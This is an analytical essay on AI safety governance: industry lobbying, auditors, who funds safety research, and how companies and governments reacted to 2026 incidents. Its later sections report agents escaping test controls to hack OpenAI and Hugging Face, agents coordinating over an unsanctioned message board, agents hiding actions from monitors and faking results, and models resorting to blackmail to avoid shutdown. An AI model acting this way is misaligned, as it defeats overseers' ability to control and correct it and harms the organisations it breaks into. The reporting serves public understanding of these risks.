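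Honest disagreement about the risk is harder to rule out. An executive who thinks a disaster very unlikely will see audits and liability as costs with no benefit. But that executive should also expect to pay very little under a liability law. If the chance of a $2 billion disaster were one in 100,000 a year, the expected bill would be $20,000 a year, hardly enough to justify a lobbying campaign. The executive could still fear baseless lawsuits or juries that blamed the company for other people's crimes. A law could address those fears by defining careful conduct precisely, and a company's response to such a definition would show whether those fears were its real objection.

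The best explanation for the companies' positions is that they gain by shifting costs to others. It predicts that they will accept cheap rules, resist expensive ones, and seek protection from liability. Anthropic is a partial exception because it cautiously supported SB 1047 and opposed the Illinois bill. Its customers may value a careful reputation, which would make these positions less costly for Anthropic than for its rivals. Even so, Anthropic accepted a risk of lawsuits when it could have joined the other companies in fighting it.

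Most of these companies benefit from weak rules, and some act to keep them weak. Nothing in the record shows that they intend the danger to continue.

### Auditors and private regulators

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of industry, and giving the public more access to policymaking. These proposals address the channels of industry influence that most worried the experts they consulted, since officials who understand the technology depend less on companies to explain it. But one expert said that technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That is fine if those rules were bad, but the staff's advice may also reflect who trained them and where they hope to work next. A waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry would help,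 but it might deter some of the best candidates.

Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety plan. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. California's AB 1405, which the legislature considered in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would create a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to identify but wouldn't change who pays them.

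Economists tested a stronger remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than pollution, but a state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, using a fee on developers.

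Ball proposes a more ambitious scheme in which several private regulators with different methods would compete for developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Fathom, which promoted the bill, employed Ball as a fellow when he wrote his paper.

Ball argues that a government agency would adapt too slowly. He estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so a law that covers only the most expensive models today may soon cover small companies too. He would regulate the leading companies as a whole, including their internal models and research practices. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly achieve this, since a small company doesn't cross them just because computing gets cheaper.

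AI developers that could choose their own private regulator would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The R Street Institute expects competition to keep private regulators honest, because one that certified unsafe models would lose its reputation, and it cites credit-rating agencies as private bodies that already provide this kind of assurance. But banks had the same reason to prefer leniency before the 2008 financial crisis. They paid those agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to investments that later collapsed.

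Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to ask how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, developers must have a regulator, and each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. Before any government payment, a regulator that invests loses 1 unit, while one that doesn't invest breaks even but detects nothing. Developers can see whether their regulator has invested, and in the case that matters most, they develop safely only if it has.

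Suppose the government pays a bounty of 3 for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. A regulator that invests scares its developers into behaving safely, catches nobody and loses 1. It would do better not to invest, but then its developers would stop being careful. The regulator also earns bounties only while some developers remain unsafe, so it gains from the danger it is supposed to remove.

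Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With the same payment of 3, a regulator now earns 2 if it invests. If it doesn't invest, it gets nothing if the government discovers its failures, so investing is worthwhile.

The government therefore still has to find out what regulators miss. If it found only a quarter of the failures, a regulator that didn't invest would keep three quarters of its payments on average. The payment would then have to be more than 4, instead of 1, to make investing worthwhile. Private regulators may reduce the number of experts the government needs, but it must keep enough to check the regulators' work.

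In the model, every developer must also have a regulator, whereas Ball's scheme is voluntary. A developer that expected to fail an honest inspection could stay out and face ordinary lawsuits instead. A compulsory scheme that covered only the largest companies, with regulators assigned by the state, would prevent this and spare startups the cost. Proposing it would also be a useful test of companies that say they want regulation, because they could not choose their inspector or hope that the rule would burden their smaller rivals.

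## Does money for AI safety follow the interests of those who pay?

Whoever pays a private regulator or a researcher can influence what they find. Most money for AI safety matches the interests of the people who provide it. Companies publish most about methods that also improve their products, and governments concentrate on threats to national security. Philanthropists are harder to classify, because some of the largest have invested in the companies whose risks they pay others to study.

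### Who pays

Philanthropists provide most of the AI safety money that outsiders can count. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

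| Payer | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security, and building up the field |
| Ten other philanthropic funders | About $150 million in 2025; about $780 million expected in 2026 | AI safety grants, partly estimated |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $159 million up to mid-2026 | Its founding budget and a fund for alignment research |
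| ARIA, a UK research agency | $74 million | A programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million in 2024 | The institute's work |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | About $9 million in 2024 and 2025 | Grants for testing models |
| Venture capitalists | About $268 million up to mid-2026 | Shares in companies that sell AI safety and security tools |

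The figures for the ten other funders come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many are best guesses and some money may be counted twice. Adding Coefficient Giving brings the philanthropic total for 2026 to about $1.8 billion. The last five rows come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of grants and events up to June 2026.

Government money probably did not overtake philanthropy around 2023, although the dataset's author concludes that it did. The dataset lists about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

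The largest gap in the table is companies' spending on their own safety teams. Frontier developers don't publish comparable totals, and their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

### Comparisons with defence

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee compares an $800 billion US military budget with $0.1 billion for AI safety worldwide. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times more on its military must believe military risk is 8,000 times greater than AI risk.

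This comparison misleads because most of a defence budget goes to things unrelated to AI, such as soldiers, fuel, ships and buildings. It also sets one government's spending against the whole world's, and much of the world's safety money comes from private donors. Even a perfectly matched ratio would not show what a government believes about the two risks, because a sensible spender considers what the next dollar will achieve. One commenter told Lee that it wasn't clear how to buy AI safety. Lee replied that if there is a 50% chance that extra spending works as well as it does in defence, it is worth at least half as much. That is a fair argument for spending more, but it doesn't make the ratio evidence of what a government believes.

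The choice of military figure can change the answer more than a thousandfold:

| US military figure for the 2027 fiscal year | Amount | Compared with $1.8 billion in philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole defence request | $1,450 billion | About 800 times |
| Request for drones, autonomy and logistics | $53.6 billion | 30 times |
| Request for AI supercomputing | $29.5 billion | 16 times |
| "Collaborative autonomy", part of the $53.6 billion | $4.5 billion | 2.5 times |
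| House committee's bill for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $1 billion | 0.6 times |

The first row comes from the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026), and the supercomputing figure comes from Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026). People most often quote $53.6 billion as the figure for military AI spending. According to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026), that sum includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

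Most of that money is also only a request. The Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates the Pentagon's drone programmes, received $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration wants to raise this to $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The House committee offered $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The administration hoped to get much of the rest through a separate $350 billion bill. By mid-October the House had proposed only $60 billion for that bill, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026)).

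Comparing what the same payer actually spent is a better way to judge what it wants. The US government gave the Autonomous Warfare Group about 23 times as much in 2026 as it gave its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The years differ, and the true ratio is probably higher because the group accounts for only part of military AI spending. But weapons also cost more than research. The US Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones, or roughly $2,900 each, and safety research doesn't need that much hardware, however strongly a government supports it. The ratio shows that the government wants autonomous weapons, but not that it wants the dangers of AI to continue.

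### What companies choose to study

The best evidence on companies is a count of their papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into the category it fitted best:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 |
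| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable in unfamiliar situations and under attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design: building AI in ways that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
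| Model organisms: building small misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control: limiting the harm a disobedient model can do | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three. It makes a chatbot much better at doing what customers ask and less likely to insult them or explain how to commit crimes. Model organisms do badly on the same measures. A company that shows its models can learn to deceive may alarm the public, encourage new rules and give lawyers evidence that it knew about the danger.

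The authors expected three areas to remain neglected: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Companies may do more research than the authors counted, since they keep some of it secret, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers. The search also missed some DeepMind work on interacting agents.

Later events partly contradicted the forecast. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists several studies of misbehaving models that Anthropic published or contributed to after the count ended, including one from June 2025 in which 16 models in tests resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic pioneered the field and might continue this work against its commercial interest. They counted no papers on multi-agent safety, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents jointly hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing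 AI models.

Newer counts from the same dataset cover all researchers, not only companies. They show 3,813 safety papers in 2025, up from 890 in 2023. Papers on learning from human feedback rose from 275 to 1,777, and papers on interpretability from 125 to 657. The counts rely on keywords, and the human-feedback papers now include a lot of ordinary product research, so these counts can't be added to Delaney's figures. They suggest that the most commercially useful method grew fastest, although interpretability, which benefits products less directly, grew almost as quickly.

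Interpretability also shows why grants can be a misleading measure of support. The dataset includes only about $1 million in grants for it. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in Delaney's count, and lists of grants don't include the salaries of Anthropic's researchers.

### What governments choose to study

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would test models for similar threats, assess foreign AI and help protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

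The American change went further because it gave CAISI, a testing body, the commercial job of promoting American AI as well. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones and were much easier for attackers to hijack. The finding may well be right, but it is also what an agency with that job would want to find. CAISI has also done less convenient work, finding security flaws in an OpenAI agent that the company then fixed for all users.

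In Britain, the new name is weaker evidence of a change in the work. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats this as a sign that the institute's agenda had shifted towards hacking. But models had become much better at hacking, so the institute would probably have tested for this under its old name too. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in a paper on preserving people's ability to read a model's reasoning. It also launched a fund for alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what its developers intend.

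ARIA, a British public funding agency, put $74 million into safety by design, one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. So public money has filled at least one gap that commercial interests left.

Both governments still prefer subjects that matter to their security agencies. A test of a model's hacking ability helps defenders decide what to prepare for, and it helps a spy agency choose which model to use. One would need to see what happens to the results to know which purpose came first.

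### Does obedience make dangerous AI usable?

An army has little use for a weapon that ignores orders. Research that makes AI obedient could therefore make dangerous AI more valuable to the people who want to use it. On this argument, security agencies and companies will pay generously for methods of controlling AI and much less for methods that remove a dangerous ability.

Learning from human feedback is the best example. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it became the standard way to turn a raw model into a product. It can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model keeps the ability to carry them out, and the developer can switch the refusals off for a favoured customer. Unlearning aims to remove that ability. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment that reduced a model's score on dangerous biology and hacking questions almost to the level of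 guessing, with little loss of other abilities. Yet companies published 31 papers on human feedback and 2 on unlearning.

That gap has innocent explanations. Unlearning for this purpose was new, and removing biology knowledge from a model may make it less useful to doctors. Unlearning does not guarantee removal either, because a developer could keep a copy of the original model.

The main reply is that any safe use of AI requires obedience. A hospital needs an obedient model as much as an army does, because a disobedient one may not stop when told to. If the worst danger is that AI escapes human control, an army that can't control its AI endangers everyone, including people who don't want the army to have AI at all.

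Either side can be right, depending on whether unreliability is keeping the user from deploying more AI. Suppose an army runs 10 autonomous systems, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, so it can expect one failure a year. If research cuts the chance to 2% and the army still runs 10 systems, it can expect 0.2 failures. If it now trusts the systems enough to run 50, it can again expect one failure a year, and it has five times as many weapons. This could happen because better reliability would remove Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons.

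Pairing alignment research with limits on how AI is used makes more sense than stopping the research, because most users of AI are not armies and many would keep using unreliable systems if it stopped. It also makes sense to ask funders who pay for obedience whether they support those limits, since a funder who wants only safer AI has no reason to oppose them.

### Do safety organisations need the threat?

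If AI became harmless, many safety organisations would have to close or find other work. They benefit from the threat in a limited sense, like a security agency whose budget grows when people are afraid. Their income has risen quickly. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It encourages the groups it supports to plan larger budgets and pay higher salaries.

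Coefficient Giving has also lowered its standard. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, it now funds work that it expects to do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, down from 2,000 times. A critic could see this as an industry looking for ways to spend its money. Coefficient Giving says that its aim isn't to move money and that it still turns down good proposals. A sensible donor with more to give would also lower its standard.

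The donors' investments give stronger grounds for suspicion. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. More and more safety money may therefore come from donors who get richer when AI companies grow. This could make them generous towards research that keeps AI usable and cautious about anything that would stop it.

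Some critics inside the safety movement add that its members help AI companies directly. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and career advisers have sent idealistic engineers to work at frontier developers. The critics say a respected safety team makes a reckless company look careful and helps it avoid stricter rules. Others reply that safety staff can influence their colleagues and warn the public if something goes wrong. The grant and the recruits may have made AI more dangerous by speeding up its development, but people who made those choices to gain influence over safety didn't intend that.

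The suspicion that donors need the threat is weaker. They lose money by giving it away, and Coefficient Giving also funds other causes. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which directs money to health programmes in poor countries. Safety researchers are more open to this suspicion than their donors, but some have acted against their own interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, moved away from its own mathematical research because it no longer expected results in time. In July 2025 METR, which measures how well AI handles long tasks, published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. An organisation that depended on exaggerating AI's abilities would have had good reason not to publish that result.

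### The same test for everyone

A fair test is whether funders pay for work that could reduce the danger or correct an exaggerated fear, but would leave them worse off. If they do, and publish the results even when they are unwelcome, that is evidence that they aren't just protecting their own interests.

| Who | Work against its interest | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Studies of deceptive models, which could lead to regulation and lawsuits | Anthropic has published several |
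| Governments | Research that would take hacking abilities away from their own agencies | None known |
| Donors with AI shares | Campaigns for speed limits, liability laws and off-switches | Tallinn lists all three among his priorities |
| Safety organisations | Findings that AI is less capable or dangerous than people fear | METR published one in 2025 |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* sets out Tallinn's priorities. Funding them could reduce the value of his investment, so they are better evidence that safety money can go against a funder's interests than a grant for research that Anthropic could use. But his fund expects to give only about $30 million in 2026, less than 2% of the philanthropic total. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't funded safety for long enough to have much of a record. A good test would be whether it pays for research that supports delaying one of OpenAI's models.

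Governments do worst on this test, but it is also hardest on them because they keep so much secret. An agency could be secretly repairing flaws that its own hackers use. A company can pass by publishing a few papers while spending far more on racing, so the share of its budget that goes to such work also matters.

### Letting someone else decide

Pooled funds are the easiest remedy, because a researcher who offends one donor can still get money from the others. FAR.AI, a safety research group, links its "diverse funding base" to its independence in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The field's funding is much less diverse. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026, and its staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that about $1 billion of its AI grants will come from Good Ventures, the foundation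 of Moskovitz and Tuna. A newer pool, Lightcone Commons, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Pooling the same few people's money gives researchers more places to apply, but it doesn't add many new opinions about what to study.

A compulsory levy would make developers pay for AI safety work without letting them choose what the money funds. At 0.5% of revenue, Anthropic alone would pay about $325 million a year at its mid-2026 annual rate of $65 billion, almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Britain made a similar change for gambling in April 2025, when it replaced betting companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy for research, prevention and treatment. Under a levy on AI revenue, however, researchers' income would grow with the industry they study. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the total for several years and dividing it among developers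 according to their size.

Somebody would still have to decide how to spend the money, and a ministry that wanted AI for intelligence work could favour research on control. Having an independent body award the grants reduces this risk. The International AI Safety Report is a partial model. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat, but Bengio and colleagues say that its independent writers had full discretion over the content. Their freedom was still limited, since governments commissioned the report and it makes no policy recommendations. A research council would need the freedom to fund work that clearly implied the council's own government should give something up.

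Such a council could start with the gaps in Delaney's count. It should set aside money for unlearning, multi-agent safety and other work that companies have little reason to do. It should also pay for independent evaluations, even where companies already run their own, because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a developer has a reason to design tests its models will pass. Finally, it should pay people to check whether the dangers are as large as its other researchers say. Five-year grants that don't depend on the answer would let them report that a danger had shrunk without losing their jobs.

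## What companies and governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers' own models broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. This gave the developers evidence of danger from outside funded research. Companies and governments that had promised to be careful if AI proved dangerous had to decide what they would give up to keep that promise.

### How control failed

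In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name.

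OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research study the attack. They spent a total of six days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the automatic checks on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied such monitoring to all its internal training and testing.

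Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

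OpenAI ran the July tests because it believed it could contain the models while it measured how dangerous they were. It was wrong.

### What the companies gave up

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
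| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security standards | Until each task met the standards |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, according to press reports in September |
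| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and smaller-scale training continued during the first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

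OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause. The models had broken into its own research systems, and further attacks on other companies could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. It might have paused for just as long even if it cared nothing about the public. The pauses also did not keep Astra off the market for long. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and 27 days later it began releasing the model with its hacking abilities restricted.

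The pauses also count against the strongest form of the coordination view. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone for weeks even though, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), America's AI leaders were coming to agree that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Competition can still explain why they didn't pause for longer, because a company can catch up more easily after losing two weeks than after losing a year.

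OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. Twenty-three days after it restarted its largest run, it found that one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

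OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has them practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This restriction may reveal more about OpenAI's preferences than the pauses do, because it could handicap the company for as long as it lasts. If OpenAI drops it after a rival gains by training online, that will be good evidence for the coordination view.

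### Anthropic's promise and its delay

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want this condition, since it loses by holding back alone. But the condition also suits a company that only wants to keep selling, because Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant.

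Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Amodei said the company had raised its safety requirements and that no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It continued smaller-scale research, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security hadn't improved enough by January.

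If the new model would earn $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $1.15 billion in revenue, far more than Anthropic's $20 million election donation. But the company could afford the delay, which it announced 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing.

The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic wants than the old pledge was, because Anthropic gives something up by delaying. It also fits the view that developers act on their own judgement of the risk, since Anthropic held back without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic may have delayed partly because a serious accident would now hurt its new shareholders, but it would still have judged that the risk was not worth taking.

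### Did the companies ask for binding limits?

Barnett argued in 2025 that companies which wanted everyone to hold back would lobby for measures that slowed everyone down. Since then, they have made several proposals:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI employees asking for US support in developing tools to control the pace of AI | No |
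| 9 September | OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules | Yes, in the US |
| 12 September | Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes independent evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries | Anthropic committed only itself, and only to the evaluators |
| 30 November | Part 2 of Amodei's essay, which proposes compulsory audits, a wait between models and government power to block training or releases | Yes, by federal law |
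| 30 November | A memo by Altman and Brockman, which proposes flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans | Possibly, depending on who sets and enforces the limits |

The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, who supports the letter, interprets it as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now.

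Signing the letter therefore required almost no sacrifice from the companies. The letter still had some substance, because the tools the signatories want could remove the excuse that nobody can verify a limit.

Amodei's September essay went further, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But agreeing that everyone should slow down doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but list competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles to doing so together.

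Amodei's November essay comes closest to what Barnett was looking for. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests letting the government block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Companies including OpenAI had resisted rules that could stop a release, but in the November memo Altman and Brockman propose that developers prove their safeguards work before their models cross each new threshold.

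Barnett can therefore no longer cite the companies' silence as evidence that they don't want a slowdown. His wider argument, that beliefs about the risk explain what companies do, holds up better. The incidents gave the companies new evidence, and they became more cautious, as he would expect. But if they thought the risk of continuing outweighed the benefit even to themselves, we would expect them to stop without waiting for a law. They mostly kept going while asking for limits on everyone, as the coordination view predicts.

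AI executives would show more convincingly that they want binding limits by lobbying for them than by writing essays. If Brockman now wants such limits, he could ask Leading the Future, the super PAC he helped fund, to support candidates who would vote for them. Anthropic could have Amodei's proposals drafted as a bill and keep supporting it even if legislators made the wait longer than he suggested.

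Some employees want to go further than their employers. Axios reported, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of this. These employees know the models well, and those who own shares could lose money if their employers followed their advice.

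### Would a slowdown favour the leaders?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories could absorb its fixed costs, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

The proposed wait between models would do less for the leaders than Sacks suggests. If two companies each take six months to develop a new model, and the follower is three months behind, a 75-day wait would lengthen each generation to eight and a half months. If both companies had to wait, the follower would still be three months behind, but the gap would shrink from half a generation to about a third. If only the leader had to wait, the follower would finish its second new model after 15 months and the leader after 17.

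Leading American developers would therefore lose ground to Chinese developers that ignored the rule. Amodei still proposes making it US law, which is some evidence that he isn't just protecting Anthropic's position. But the chip export controls he supports could offset some of that loss.

A wait does favour companies with plenty of cash. A startup that spent $500 million a month would need another $1.25 billion to get through each 75-day wait. Anthropic could cover that many times over with the money from its stock-market listing. Congress could meet this objection by exempting small companies, as California did with Anthropic's support. If Anthropic opposed an exemption this time, Sacks's accusation would be much more convincing.

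The limits that Altman and Brockman propose could either hurt or help the leading developer. If it had to stop at a threshold, it would lose ground to rivals that hadn't reached it yet. But if it could pass the threshold by proving its safeguards were adequate, it might do so while poorer rivals were still preparing their proof. Who sets the standard of proof is therefore as important as the threshold itself.

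### Governments gave up less

The Trump administration had already shown that it was willing to block AI models. Its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to suspend both models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

The Trump administration opposes general limits on AI. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he would not allow any global regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He described AI as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling. Someone who sincerely believed this would reject a slowdown even without a rival. But the administration's readiness to restrict particular models also fits the view that it wants a danger it can control, because case-by-case decisions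 leave power with its own officials.

On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. By the end of November Congress had enacted no new AI laws, although members had proposed measures such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which an article published by Rep. Lieu's office describes.

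Regulators have made inquiries too. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The European Union has also asked companies for information. These inquiries could reveal what companies knew about the risks and when, which is evidence needed to judge their intentions, but they don't limit what anyone may build.

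The United States and China made slightly more progress. In September they agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both countries gain from hearing quickly about escaped agents even while they race each other, so their willingness to share warnings doesn't show that either would accept limits on its own AI development.

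On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any "major military operation" without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No sensible government wants software to start a war, so this promise requires little of either country. It could still let both countries use drones that choose their own targets, as long as a person had launched the operation.

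In the same week, the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this may prefer a race it expects to win over a slowdown that binds both sides. Better inspections would not change its mind, but losing its lead or an accident showing that its own models were dangerous too might.

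### Would a limited disaster bring regulation?

Some safety advocates hope that a disaster small enough to recover from will persuade governments to act. Governments have responded this way before. In 1962 the US Congress passed a stalled drug bill after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The US–China alert channel looks like a similar response, although the two governments may have wanted it before July.

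A disaster can also change what people accept. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, complains that "we do tolerate significant AI failures" but not airline crashes. He thinks the AI industry could come to judge its success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash.

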